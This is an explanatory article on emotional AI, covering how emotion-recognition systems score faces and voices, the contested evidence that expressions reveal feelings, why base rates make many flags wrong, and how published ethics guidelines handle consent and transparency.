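# Guidelines for the Ethical Use of Emotional AI, and the Case for Consent and Transparency

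## What is emotional AI, and how well does it read feelings?

Emotional AI is software that infers, classifies or responds to human feelings. It estimates how a person feels from something a device can record, such as a face, a voice, a heartbeat or a written message. It is also called emotion AI or emotion recognition, and engineers often call the field affective computing, after a 1997 book by Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Psychologists use the word affect for all felt states, from brief anger to a mood that lasts a week. Businesses that measure these states in advertising, shops, job interviews or call centres call the work affect analytics.

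Since the mid-2010s, researchers, companies and standards bodies have written guidelines for the ethical use of emotional AI. Most rely on telling people about the analysis and getting their consent. How much this can achieve depends on what the software can detect, because consenting to an accurate reading of one's mood is different from consenting to one that is often wrong.

*Ethical considerations in emotion recognition technologies* (Katirai, 2023) reviews 43 publications and lists thirteen areas of use, from insurance to policing. Carmakers and haulage firms want to monitor drivers to improve road safety and protect drivers' mental health. Designers of tools for autistic children have built games that prompt a child to name an emotion, act it out and spot it in other people. They have also built a "smart" mirror for the same purpose, though health professionals in its first trial thought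 its range of emotions too narrow and worried that children would find it uncomfortable. Doctors might use the software to tailor care to a patient. Retailers would like to adjust recommendations to a shopper's mood, and one defence of the idea compares it to living in a small town where everybody knows your name. Employers have heard that it can protect staff well-being, for instance by picking up signs of harassment. *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Stark and Hoey, 2021) names hiring as another growing market. Nearly all of these benefits depend on the software reading emotions correctly.

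### From signal to score

A phone company that wants to spot angry customers might use emotional AI to analyse their calls. Software cuts a recording of the caller's voice into short pieces and turns each piece into numbers, called features, that describe qualities such as pitch, loudness and pace. (With a camera, the features might describe the corners of the mouth or the position of the eyebrows.) A model trained on thousands of labelled recordings compares these numbers with the patterns it has learned and produces a score, such as "anger 0.8". Based on the score, a supervisor might join the call, or the company might move the caller to a different queue.

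In a typical system, the 0.8 score is the weight the model gives to the label "anger" relative to the other labels on its list. It does not measure how angry the caller is. It also does not mean an 80% chance that the caller is angry, unless someone has checked that about 80 in every 100 callers with that score really were angry, which requires some other way of knowing who was angry.

Guidelines use fixed terms for the parties with a stake in that call. The developer built the model. The deployer, here the phone company, uses it on people. The data subject is the person whose feelings the system infers, who is often not the developer's customer and may never have heard of the developer. The recording can count as biometric data, meaning data that comes from a person's body or behaviour. Specialists speak of soft biometrics when a company uses such data only to describe or sort people ("male,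 about forty, irritated") without identifying them by name.

The middle of this process has changed a good deal. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace the shift in *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to October 2026. Engineers used to choose the features by hand. Later, neural networks learned their own features, but each network could do only the task it was trained for. The newest systems adapt large language models, the kind behind general chatbots, by adding components that convert sound, images or bodily signals into a form the model can process. The user supplies a recording and a written question, such as which emotion the speaker expresses. The model writes its answer one word fragment at a time, each time picking the most probable next fragment given the question, the recording and the answer so far. The answer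 may be a single label, a set of numbers or a paragraph of explanation. Wu and colleagues report that these general models now perform competitively with specialised ones and handle a wider range of tasks. As a result, a company may no longer need to buy a dedicated product to read emotions.

### Who supplies the labels

A model learns from labeled examples, and the labels usually come from strangers who looked at a picture or listened to a clip and decided what it showed. According to Wu and colleagues, about forty people judged each photograph in RAF-DB, a set of some 15,000 faces from the web. AffectNet has roughly 319,000 photographs, each judged by only one or two people. MELD, a common test for emotion in conversation, consists of 13,708 clips from the television comedy *Friends*, each judged by three people.

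A viewer who labels a *Friends* clip as angry is naming an emotion the actor performed and may not have felt. Researchers therefore distinguish felt emotion (what the person experiences) from expressed emotion (what the face, voice or body shows) and perceived emotion (what an onlooker takes it to be). Katirai cites a paper by Hernandez and colleagues that finds "an obvious mismatch" among them. For example, a caller who is frightened about a bill may raise their voice, and all three listeners may label it as anger. A model trained on those labels will learn to call this anger too, and its answer will count as correct in the developer's test.

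Some datasets come closer to the feeling itself. DEAP pairs brain and body recordings with 32 participants' ratings of their own reactions to music videos. SEED labels each brain recording by the film clip the viewer was watching, so a recording counts as negative if the researchers chose the clip as negative. Both methods can mislabel feelings, because people misremember and respond to the wording of the question, and a film that saddens one viewer may bore another. These datasets are also small, because each recording needs equipment and a willing volunteer.

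The judges' backgrounds also matter. Katirai cites a concern from Andrew McStay, a longtime researcher of the industry, that white Westerners often do the labelling for products that companies sell around the world.

### What the systems assume an emotion is

A developer who picks a list of labels has also picked a theory of emotion, knowingly or not.

The most influential theory of emotion is basic emotion theory, which the American psychologist Paul Ekman developed in the 1970s. It holds that a small number of emotions, usually anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, are inborn and that each has its own pattern of bodily changes, including a characteristic facial expression. If that is true, it makes sense to use a camera to read feelings. In 2018 Microsoft told customers of its Emotion API that the emotions on its list were "cross-culturally and universally communicated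 with particular facial expressions" (quoted in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of the evidence on faces by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019).

Appraisal theories explain emotions by how a person evaluates what is happening. Rain may please a farmer and disappoint a child because they have different goals (an example from Wu and colleagues). *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) sets out a version in which particular evaluations directly produce particular parts of an expression, and observers estimate those evaluations before naming an emotion. On this account, a raised eyebrow is a clue to how someone sees their situation, and it is harder to interpret without knowing what that situation is.

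According to the theory of constructed emotion, associated above all with the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who led the 2019 review, the body produces only basic feelings of being good or bad, calm or stirred up. People make anger or fear out of these feelings using concepts they have learned and the setting they are in. On this view, anger has no fixed facial expression for a camera to detect.

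Many systems rate people on scales instead of assigning them named emotions. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal from calm to activated. Some systems add dominance, the sense of being in control, which helps to separate anger from fear. A newer proposal, semantic space theory, treats emotional life as a blend of more than twenty kinds of emotion without sharp boundaries. Its proponents, Dacher Keltner, Jeffrey Brooks and Alan Cowen, reject both the sharp categories of basic emotion theory and the constructivist account. The theory has a large body of data behind it, but also a commercial interest, since their paper appears in the publication list of Hume AI, a company that sells software for analysing audio.

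Stark and Hoey offer a taxonomy of these theories that is useful for looking at products. They sort models by whether they treat emotion mainly as a drive to act (the motivational family, which includes basic emotion theory), an evaluation, or a felt experience. Hybrid theories, such as Barrett's, mix these. They then combine this classification with the kind of proxy data a system collects, meaning observable signals, such as a frown or a raised voice, that stand in for a feeling others can't observe.

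| Kind of proxy data | Typical signals | Example of a system with a motivational model |
|---|---|---|
| Physiological | Facial expression, gait | Facial analysis |
| Auditory | Tone and cadence of the voice | Voice diagnostics |
| Haptic | Skin conductivity, blood flow | Skin-response sensors |
| Behavioural | Phone and keyboard use over time | "Digital phenotyping" |
| Semantic | Words, emoji | Sentiment analysis |
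| Social | Interactions between people in a setting | None listed |

Most commercial systems belonged to the motivational family when Stark and Hoey wrote. Their evaluative and experiential examples are fewer and mostly experimental. One, BayesACT, predicts the emotions people would consider appropriate in a given social situation, and researchers have tested it in assistive technology for people with dementia. The taxonomy shows that the meaning of a measurement depends on the theory of emotion behind it. Heart rate is key evidence of emotion under one theory and very weak evidence under another, so a developer who claims to detect stress from a pulse is relying on a theory that scientists still dispute.

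### Can a face reveal a feeling?

The best-known attempt to settle part of that argument is the review by Barrett and colleagues. The five researchers came from psychology, neuroscience and computing, and two of them said their own earlier papers had taken the usual view of faces for granted.

They began with the logic. Anyone who sees a scowl and concludes that a person is angry makes a reverse inference, which requires the probability of anger given a scowl, written p(anger | scowl). Most experiments measure the opposite, the probability of a scowl given anger. To get from one to the other, Barrett and colleagues set four conditions:

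- Reliability: angry people scowl often enough.
- Specificity: people who are not angry rarely scowl.
- Generalisability: the pattern holds across studies, situations and cultures.
- Validity: the person really is angry, as shown by evidence that does not depend on an observer's opinion.

They used a scale from earlier researchers, on which a rate of 70% to 90% counts as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak.

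In a typical study, experimenters show people a film clip or stage an event that should produce an emotion, ask them what they feel, and record which facial muscles move. The largest pooled analysis that Barrett and colleagues drew on combined 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the predicted face in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The correlation between the strength of the emotion and the strength of the expression was 0.31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. That is better than chance but weak on the chosen scale. Specificity was largely unknown because most studies did not report how often people make the face without the feeling.

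Individual studies show why the link between faces and feelings is loose. Of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 produced the full smile, with raised cheeks, that researchers regard as the sign of real happiness, and all 8 did so while interacting with other people. In a second group, 25 of 119 produced it. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners take for fear. Agreement about which emotion a face shows is high when experimenters give people a short list of words to choose from, but falls when people can use their own words. Barrett and colleagues stressed that faces carry a great deal of social information, but held that "it is not possible to confidently infer happiness from a smile" and that commercial systems detect facial movements, not emotions.

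In *Debate*, an exchange with two critics, Keltner and Cordaro defend expression research but accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression. They argue that the science has moved on to signals that combine face, voice, gaze, touch and body movement, so a test of faces alone misses much of what people express. A study that Bownds (2020) excerpts on a science blog found 16 patterns of facial expression that went with particular contexts, such as weddings, fireworks and sporting competitions, similarly around the world. About 70% of the variation in these associations was shared across all 12 world regions. This is good evidence that expressions are not arbitrary, but it links faces to occasions, and we can learn little from a guest's expression at a wedding about whether that guest is happy. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* comes closer to linking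 faces with feelings. It identifies 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences, based on 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan.

Researchers disagree about whether the same data show that emotions reliably come with their predicted facial expressions. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, published a later version of the pooled analysis. The average co-occurrence was 0.13 for the complete predicted expression and 0.23 when partial expressions also counted, and the correlation was 0.30. They concluded that the six classic emotions do not reliably come with their predicted faces. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a comment on that paper, draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that the association is as large as one and a half times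 the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the pooled effects in personality and social psychology.

A correlation of 0.30 is respectable for a scientist who wants to know whether emotions and faces are connected at all, but poor for a company that wants to know what a particular customer feels, because one measure accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other. The strength of the link also depends on the emotion. *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* (2013), a review of laboratory experiments, found that smiling follows amusement closely, while people who feel surprise or disgust make the textbook expression only in a minority of cases. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios and found that, of 13 emotion categories,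 only fear, happiness and surprise showed moderate reliability and specificity.

### What an accuracy score measures

Developers can still report high accuracy, and their scores may be correct, but Barrett and colleagues point out that "accuracy" in this field usually means agreement with human judges. In a 2017 contest, 38 programs tried to identify facial muscle movements in everyday photographs. Their accuracy was below 83%, compared with above 90% for the best software on well-lit, posed, frontal faces. Those programs belong to an earlier generation, and a better one could match human coders completely, but it would still be measuring muscle movements rather than feelings. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020) observe in *The emotion–facial expression link* that several automatic tools were built on the assumption that facial expressions correspond to feelings.

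Recent tests of general-purpose models have the same problem. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) includes an example in which models are shown a photograph and asked to choose the most prominent expression from eight options. The official answer is sadness. InternVL3.5-8B answered "neutral" and LLaVA-Next answered "surprise", both without giving reasons. InternVL3-8B also chose "neutral", explaining that the eyebrows were relaxed, the mouth was closed, and there were no strong emotional cues. This example shows how hard it can be to decide whether a model is wrong, though not how often models are wrong. The model may have misread the face, or the face may have been fairly blank, in which case the judges who called it sad either saw something the model did not or guessed. If the photograph came from the web, as those in RAF-DB and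 AffectNet did, nobody asked the person in it what they were feeling. The test also uses a fixed list of options, a format that raises agreement among human participants.

The same caution applies to voice and to systems that combine several signals. Emotional speech datasets range from short performances by actors, as in CREMA-D (7,442 clips), to natural talk, as in MSP-Podcast (about 152,000 clips with at least five judges each). A model that does well on CREMA-D has learned to recognise acted emotions such as anger. A high score on the *Friends* clips means that a model's labels match viewers' judgements of what sitcom characters seem to feel when the script and soundtrack are available.

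Datasets can also lose their hard cases before testing starts. Wu and colleagues give the example of FI, a set of social media images labeled with the emotions they evoke in viewers. Its makers kept only 25.9% of the candidate images after a majority vote among the judges. Tests on FI therefore cover only the images that people found easiest to agree about, whereas a phone company's callers are not filtered this way.

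More signals and more context might well improve the readings, and both sides of the dispute over faces would expect them to. But Barrett and colleagues note that in anger skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same, and that pooled studies have found no pattern of bodily changes that reliably identifies a single emotion. To use context, a system also has to collect data on where a person is, who is with them and what happened a minute ago. Katirai reports a warning from McStay and colleagues that the push for context would bring more invasive data collection. People may therefore have more reason to refuse a more accurate system.

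### Why most of the flags can be wrong

Even if there were no labelling problem and everyone knew who was angry, a decent system could still be wrong about most of the people it flags as angry. The following numbers are invented.

A call centre takes 1,000 calls, and 50 of the callers are angry. The system catches 80% of the angry callers, which makes 40, and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 950 callers who are not angry, which makes 95. The supervisor sees 135 flags, and 40 of them are right:

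(0.8 × 50) ÷ (0.8 × 50 + 0.1 × 950) = 40 ÷ 135 ≈ 30%

So about seven in ten of the callers flagged as angry are not angry. The developer could still advertise 89.5% accuracy, because the system sorted 895 of the 1,000 callers correctly, but a system that never flagged anyone would score 95%.

The cause is the base rate, the share of angry people among all callers. If half of the callers had been angry, the same system would have produced 400 correct flags and 50 wrong ones, so nearly nine in ten flags would have been right. A developer's figures from a test set with equal numbers of angry and calm recordings are therefore a poor guide to how often its flags will be right in a call centre where anger is rare. The same problem arises when a car monitors its driver for a rare state or a school looks for the one distressed pupil in a class.

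Real results are likely to be worse than in the example, because the 80% would in practice measure agreement with listeners, not with callers. A crude video system that detected only the textbook scowl, and never missed one, would catch 11 of the 50 angry callers if they scowled at the 22% average rate from the pooled studies. Modern models use other cues and should do better, but a score against judges' labels doesn't measure how much better they detect what people actually feel.

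When emotional AI misreads someone, the harm depends on who acts on the result. A caller wrongly flagged as irritated loses nothing by reaching a more patient agent, but a job applicant wrongly marked as anxious may be rejected and never learn why.

### Consent and transparency in plain words

Consent is agreement that is informed, specific, freely given and open to withdrawal. The phone company's caller gives informed consent if they know that software will analyse their voice for emotion. Their consent is specific if they agree to that analysis, not just to "recording for quality purposes". It is freely given if they can refuse and still get the bill sorted out, and open to withdrawal if they can change their mind later and the company acts on it.

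Transparency means telling people that a system is operating, what it infers, for what purpose and how reliably. A company can be transparent without asking for consent, for instance by putting up a sign at a shop entrance, but it cannot get consent without being transparent, because people cannot agree to something they do not know about. Of the four things to tell people, reliability is the easiest to leave out. A candid notice from the company in the invented example would have to tell callers that the system tries to detect anger and that about 70% of its detections are wrong.

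## What do the guidelines for emotional AI ask for?

Most guidelines for emotional AI call for telling people what the software does, and several call for the company to ask permission first. Most don't go as far as requiring a notice that tells callers most anger detections are wrong. The guidelines differ on who must inform people and ask permission, whose agreement counts, and what a company must get right before it asks.

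The main sets of guidelines appeared between 2015 and 2024. Academics wrote half of them. The others came from a nonprofit, a team of mostly Microsoft researchers, an initiative with ties to the software company Hume AI, and a working group at IEEE, the engineers' professional body. All are soft law, meaning standards, codes and guidelines that courts don't enforce directly.

### The early lists

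The oldest set comes from the psychologist Roddy Cowie, who listed eight ethical obligations for people working in the field in a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of Affective Computing* (2015). Katirai, whose review also compares five sets of guidelines, finds that Cowie relies heavily on developers' judgement. He says they should watch for ethical problems, act to prevent them, and be certain that their software will do nothing to others that they would not accept themselves. They should also make "realistic assessments" of what a system can do and what could go wrong, and their systems should not deceive people or betray their trust. In a 2012 paper, Cowie had judged many applications ethically neutral, but he already treated a machine that simulates feelings it does not have as a kind of lie.

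An engineer can apply Cowie's version of the golden rule from the start of a project, without settling what an emotion is. But engineers are often in a very different position from the people their software analyses. An engineer with a secure job may not mind if a camera scores his face in an interview, while an applicant whose expressions the system tends to misread has much more to lose. Asking the applicant would help correct for this, but Katirai records no item on consent in Cowie's list.

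*Uncertainty in emotion recognition* (2019), by Agnieszka Landowska of Gdańsk University of Technology, draws on several years of experiments and observational studies. It concludes that developers neither express nor address the uncertainty in emotion recognition systems enough, and that users do not know about it. Landowska therefore addressed "postulates" to developers, users and researchers. As Katirai summarises them, they call for detailed descriptions of each system, some indication of "confidence or uncertainty", guidelines for how people label training data, and a purpose that the developer or deployer fixes in advance. A published reply, *Response to "Uncertainty in emotion recognition"* (2019), treats the postulates as normative guidelines and adds that chatbots acting as therapists pose considerable challenges of their own.

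In the call centre, Landowska's demand would require telling a supervisor who sees "anger 0.8" how often such a score is right. This would help callers if it made the supervisor slower to act on a flag. It would not tell callers anything, because the supervisor is the system's user.

In the same year Andrew McStay, of Bangor University, and Pamela Pavliscak published a checklist called *Emotional Artificial Intelligence: Guidelines for Ethical Use*. It is not in *Outputs*, the publication list of McStay's research group, the Emotional AI Lab, and Katirai's summary is the best guide to its contents. Its limits on use are the strictest of the three early sets of guidelines. It rules out using emotional AI to assess people and allows it only where the user clearly benefits, which would seem to exclude software that scores job applicants. It warns that collecting data in public places "may be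 unwanted or invasive" and tells developers to seek an ethical review when they are unsure whether a system is acceptable.

McStay and Pavliscak also want a plan for what happens if a system detects signs of a mental health problem. A company that installs voice analysis to spot irritated customers could easily overlook this, and may then find evidence that one of them is in crisis when no one on staff has the job of responding.

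The *Online Targeting* report from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation presented the checklist as an example of best practice, according to Universities Wales' *Understanding the implications of emotional artificial intelligence*.

### From questions to a checklist

The researchers who build these systems were also becoming uneasy. In 2019 their conference, Affective Computing and Intelligent Interaction, held its first panel on misuse. Gretchen Greene, a member of the panel, led the work on affective computing at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and campaign groups. Her paper *The Ethics of AI and Emotional Intelligence* (2020) offers questions instead of rules to anyone thinking about how society should develop and use AI.

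The questions came from conversations with more than 200 people in industry, universities, government, civil society and the media. They cover accuracy, privacy, autonomy, communication and how the field fits into existing frameworks. One question Greene works through is who has access to the inferences when software detects depression. Access can matter more than the software itself, because a patient might get treatment if only they and a doctor see the result, but might lose their job if an employer sees it.

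Greene's guidance sets no rules, so a company can't break it. It mostly helps by clarifying terms. Greene largely avoids the term "emotion recognition" because people used it so inconsistently that criticisms seemed broader than they were. The report separates several things a system might do: recognise a smile, recognise the emotion a person means to convey or conveys by accident, predict what an onlooker would think the person feels, or recognise what the person actually feels. A company that tells its customers "we analyse emotions" has not told them which of these it does.

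Greene acknowledges that the conversations had a bias. Most took place in the United States or Britain, all were in English, and the pandemic forced the cancellation of meetings in Hong Kong and Brazil.

Greene then joined a group that did write rules. *Guidelines for Assessing and Minimizing Risks of Emotion Recognition Applications* (Hernandez, Lovejoy, et al., 2021) contains a checklist of 12 guidelines. Seven of the nine authors worked at Microsoft, and another was Rosalind Picard, the founder of affective computing. They wrote it because cheap sensors and ready-made software had made emotion recognition available to people who did not know its limits.

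They first searched for commercial uses and found them in market research, hiring, transport, security, education and mental health. They then sorted the possible harms with a scheme Microsoft already used for AI in general. People can lose access to something important, such as a job or a loan. They can suffer physical or emotional injury, for example if they rely on an app when they need a trained counsellor. They can also lose privacy or freedom, for example if an employer captures feelings that staff never agreed to share.

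The guidelines fall under four headings, which Hernandez and colleagues call the 4Cs: communication, consent, calibration and contingency. Each has three guidelines. Those on communication are the most distinctive, since they govern the words that a company uses for its results:

- Predictions: do not present an output as the truth about someone's emotions, and do not use it to make value judgements about people.
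- Granularity: describe the system in specific language that its users can understand in their own situation.
- Transparency: tell users what the system is for, what its limits are, and which people and activities it was designed to handle.

Two photographs of the tennis player Serena Williams show why the wording matters. An algorithm given only her face would probably label it "anger". Given the wider picture, which shows her raising a fist after a victory, it would probably choose "excitement". The second label is more plausible, but Hernandez and colleagues point out that neither version of the algorithm can establish how she felt without asking her, and that even her answer might depend on how the question was framed. This contrasts with Microsoft's 2018 claim about universal expressions.

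Hernandez and colleagues treat the consent procedure as a way to work out what a system can do, how it handles data, and what its benefits and risks are. Katirai adds, from the rest of the checklist, that consent must be free and based on real understanding. People should also be able to delete their data, adjust the system and give feedback on it, and a human should stay involved in how it operates.

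Hernandez and colleagues also comment on McStay and Pavliscak's checklist of 15 guidelines on personal, relationship and societal implications. They regard it as complementary to their own guidelines but say it is unclear how McStay and Pavliscak derived or evaluated it. The same question applies to nearly all of these sets of guidelines. They are the considered opinions of informed people, and none comes with a trial showing that companies that follow it do less harm.

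### Developers and operators

*An Ethical Framework for Guiding the Development of Affectively-Aware Artificial Intelligence* (Ong, 2021) separates the duties of those who develop such AI from the duties of those who deploy it. Desmond Ong, then at the National University of Singapore, believed it was the first framework to do so. Ong calls those who deploy the AI "operators" and the data subject the "emoter". The framework aims to address cases where both developer and operator could deny responsibility. Suppose a company in Singapore buys software trained on white European faces, and the software misreads Singaporean customers. The developer could say it never promised that the software would read them accurately, and the company could say it had no way to inspect the product.

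The framework has two main principles, provable beneficence and responsible stewardship. Provable beneficence is mainly the developer's job, and requires the developer to show that the system benefits the people it analyses more than it harms them. Since a system that doesn't work cannot help anyone, the developer must establish scientific validity, minimise bias, check that the system works on new groups of people, and be open about how it built the system and what its limits are. Responsible stewardship is mainly the operator's job. The operator must stick to a purpose set in advance, check whether the real effects match the intended ones, respect privacy, consent and data ownership, train its staff, and protect the data.

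In the Singaporean case, Ong holds the operator responsible for the deployment and its consequences. But only the developer can test and retrain the model, so the operator must demand proof during contract negotiations that the model works on the intended population. The operator must also supply data for the tests, and the developer must cooperate. This is more practical than a general call for fairness because a buyer knows what to ask for and when.

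The duty to fix a purpose in advance guards against what Ong calls mission creep. The example is a bank that collects customers' emotional expressions "to better understand our customers", a purpose too vague to rule out any use. The bank first uses the data to improve service in its branches, but later someone tries using it to predict who will repay a loan. The data may not be valid for that, and customers who agreed to help improve service did not agree to a credit check.

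Checking outcomes addresses unintended harms. To improve its lessons, a school might install software that estimates pupils' attention. If teachers then mark down inattentive pupils, children with attention deficits or trouble at home will suffer most, even though the software works as intended.

Ong's rules on consent are the most detailed of the academic sets. Emoters should consent to any collection of data. In private settings, such as a car or a home, the operator should seek explicit consent, because people may not realise they are sharing emotional information even when they know they are using the device. Where asking everyone is not feasible, as in a public space, the operator should put up prominent signs. People should be able to opt out and have their existing data destroyed. The operator should explain exactly how it uses the data, report changes to the software, and say whether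 the analysis happens on the device or on a remote server.

The guidelines make a large exception for public spaces, where a sign takes the place of consent and a shopper who objects can do little except leave. Deletion is also harder to provide there, since a shop that has not identified its visitors cannot easily find the data of the one who complains. Ong recognizes some of this difficulty and asks regulators to pay special attention where people cannot opt out, naming AI-assisted hiring, the monitoring of employees and students, and surveillance for public safety.

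Two of Ong's suggestions have no close counterpart in the other sets. One is that operators appoint an internal "consumer advocate" to ask managers whether people consented to a new use of their data. The other is that regulators require advertisements for emotional AI to discuss its limitations and risks, much as advertisements for medicines do. The discussion would include who the people in the training data were and what they were doing when the data was collected.

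### The Hume Initiative's six principles

Most guidelines try to make emotional AI acceptable by setting conditions on it. The Hume Initiative's *Ethical Guidelines for Empathic AI* also list the uses the initiative supports if the risks are under control and those it will never support. AI ethicists, safety engineers, social scientists and lawyers advised on the lists. The initiative defines "empathic AI" as any technology explicitly designed to respond to cues of emotion.

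The Hume Initiative's *Guiding Principles* sets out six principles first written by an ethics committee: beneficence, emotional primacy, scientific legitimacy, inclusivity, transparency and consent. The initiative derives the other five from beneficence, which holds that developers should deploy a system only if its benefits to well-being substantially outweigh its harms. The measures of well-being include people's own reports, their health, whether they reach their goals, and their emotional expressions. The last measure is awkward because it would let a developer use readings of emotion as evidence that reading emotions does people good, and facial expressions are a weak guide to what any one person feels.

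Emotional primacy, the most original of the six principles, forbids treating emotions as a means to somebody else's end. The Hume Initiative argues that an AI system that receives people's emotional behaviour as input and aims to raise sales or engagement can learn to exploit those emotions without anyone telling it to. For example, if a customer spends more when lonely, a shopping app optimised only for revenue could learn to find the customer's lonely moments, and perhaps to prolong them. The principle rules out that target, so the app would be unacceptable even if the customer had agreed to its terms of service.

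The initiative asks for more on consent than any other set of guidelines. Before deploying empathic AI, a developer must get "ongoing informed consent" from the "individuals or communities whom it affects". A signature on the first day is not enough, because people learn over time how a technology affects them and should be free to stop when they no longer think it does them good. The requirement also covers people other than the customer, so the developer of a smart speaker that listens for stress would need the consent of the owner's children and guests.

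But the words "or communities" loosen the rule. A works council or a residents' association might consent on behalf of people who would have refused. The principle leaves unclear when a community may decide for its members.

Hume AI's *Use case guidelines*, an undated page for developers, require every commercial application built on the company's software to follow the initiative's ethical guidelines. They also direct developers never to assume a one-to-one mapping between expression and experience, and to test applications in every population where they will use them.

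Hume AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) applies to all users of its services and is much less detailed on this point. It requires "clear, affirmative consent" before anyone replicates another person's voice. Customers must disclose when people are dealing with an AI agent, and must not infringe privacy rights or deploy surveillance tools. The policy does not mention consent to the analysis of someone's emotions or refer to the initiative's principles.

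A phone company that read only the policy would learn that it needs permission to copy a caller's voice, but not that the principles also require permission to judge the caller's mood. The difference may exist because fake voices are an obvious danger of voice-generating products. Hume AI has not necessarily dropped the principle, because the policy supplements other terms and the developer page sets its own requirement. But the policy is the document that warns customers they may lose their accounts, and its conditions do not include consent to emotional analysis.

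### The IEEE standard

IEEE published its *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy* (IEEE 7014-2024) in June 2024, five years after authorising the project. In the standard, "emulated empathy" means AI that identifies, responds to or simulates feelings without having them, so the term covers both a chatbot that sounds sympathetic and a camera that scores faces. The standard aims to give "clear and practical guidance" on designing systems that promote human flourishing and protect users from bias, abuse and exploitation. It is free to download for personal use.

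Unlike the academic sets, the standard was developed through a formal process of committee work and approval. At the end of 2020 the working group had 28 voting members and 85 interested participants. In Technology and Society's *Emulated Empathy and Ethics in Action* (2021), members said they had trouble agreeing on basic terms. Some thought the group could find universal ethical answers by stating the problems clearly enough, while others thought ethics depends on local circumstances, and the group had not reconciled these views. McStay was one of the contributors, so the discussions included some of the thinking behind the 2019 checklist.

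IEEE also offers guidance on developing, deploying and decommissioning these systems. Decommissioning gets little attention in the other sets of guidelines, but it matters for data about feelings. When a company closes a service that has recorded its customers' moods for several years, the recordings remain until someone deletes them.

Before publication the group's chair, Ben Bland, explained its aims in IEEE's *How do you feel about machines that can read your emotions?*. Bland argued that emotional data is more intimate than a name or address, so the group was working on norms for privacy, "meaningful consent" and limits on the use of data. It was also considering how much such rules might hinder accessibility, business and innovation. For transparency, Bland said, the makers of a system should explain to anyone it might affect how and why it selects emotional data, builds a model of a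 person's state and acts on that model. Members also developed a toolkit, xplAInr, to help different groups of people understand a system, starting with its developers.

IEEE lists the working group's meetings as inactive since publication. Work has moved to a newer standard, IEEE 7014.1 (IEEE, 2026), which extends the approach to general-purpose AI that companies sell as partners or companions.

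### How the wording compares

| Guideline set | On consent | On transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Cowie (2015) | No separate item | Assess systems realistically; do not deceive people |
| Landowska (2019) | No separate item | Describe the system in enough detail and indicate uncertainty |
| McStay and Pavliscak (2019) | Consent must be free, meaningful and based on understanding | No separate item |
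| Greene (2020) | Questions about privacy and autonomy, no rule | Questions about communication, no rule |
| Hernandez and colleagues (2021) | Informed consent, covering capabilities, data handling, privacy and benefits | Tell users the purpose, limits and intended situations |
| Ong (2021) | Consent to any data collection; signs in public where asking is not feasible; opt-out and deletion | Explain the exact use of data and any changes; disclose training data and limitations |
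| The Hume Initiative | "Ongoing informed consent" of the individuals or communities affected | Show people how a system uses their data; explain benefits and risks in a "provably understandable" way |
| IEEE working group, before publication | "Meaningful consent" and limits on data use | Explain data selection, modelling and actions to anyone potentially affected |

For the first three rows, the entries follow Katirai's summary.

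The most important difference between the guidelines is whose consent counts. Hernandez and colleagues write mainly about users. On a fitness app, the user is also the data subject, but in automated hiring the user could be the recruiter, and even a recruiter who fully understands the system can't consent for the applicant. Hernandez and colleagues also worry about people losing job opportunities, which suggests they have applicants in mind too, but a company could exploit the ambiguity of "user." Ong and The Hume Initiative avoid this ambiguity by naming the emoter and the people affected.

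The guidelines also differ in timing. Ong's rules apply mainly when an operator collects data and when it changes the software or its use. Under the initiative's guidelines, consent can lapse even if neither changes, because people have come to dislike what the system does to them. This protects people better but is more work for a company, which has to keep asking for consent or at least keep making it easy to leave.

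On reliability, Landowska's demand for a statement of uncertainty comes closest to the call centre's candid notice. The Hume Initiative's phrase "provably understandable" adds a useful test. A company would have to check whether people understood an explanation, perhaps by asking a sample of callers what they think the system does. A long privacy policy that customers accept without reading would fail this test.

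### Why a low count does not mean low importance

Katirai broke five of the sets (Cowie; Landowska; McStay and Pavliscak; Hernandez and colleagues; Ong) into 57 items, 30 on design and 27 on implementation, and sorted them into themes. A defined scope for use was the most common theme, with 7 items. Ethical decision-making, fairness and privacy had 6 each, transparency had 5 and consent had 4. The lower count for consent does not necessarily mean that the experts consider it unimportant.

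The ranking of the themes is unreliable, partly because moving one or two items would change it. The theme counts add up to exactly 57, so each item went under a single theme even when it covered several. Ong, for example, puts privacy, consent and data ownership into one sub-principle. Katirai cites Ong in the discussion of privacy but not under the consent theme, although Ong says that people should consent to any data collection. Ong isn't under the transparency theme either, despite having a sub-principle with that name.

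Consent also depends on rules grouped under other themes. Consent is specific only if the company has fixed a purpose, which is part of defined scope. Katirai calls transparency a prerequisite for consent. Withdrawing consent has little effect unless people can delete their data, which counts as user control (3 items). Scope, transparency, consent and user control account for 19 of the 57 items, or a third. Some of these items have little to do with consent, such as the rule that a system must clearly benefit its user, but the items that bear on consent still make up much more than 4 of the 57.

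A theme may appear often in guidelines because it is easier to address. Katirai notes that issues such as bias and representativeness often get priority because they seem open to technical fixes. An engineer can add more faces to a dataset, but giving a warehouse worker a real choice about monitoring is much harder, so guidelines may include fewer recommendations about it.

The number of guidelines on a subject doesn't determine how strict each one is. Consent is one of the Hume Initiative's six principles, but a developer who followed it literally could not deploy anything without getting consent.

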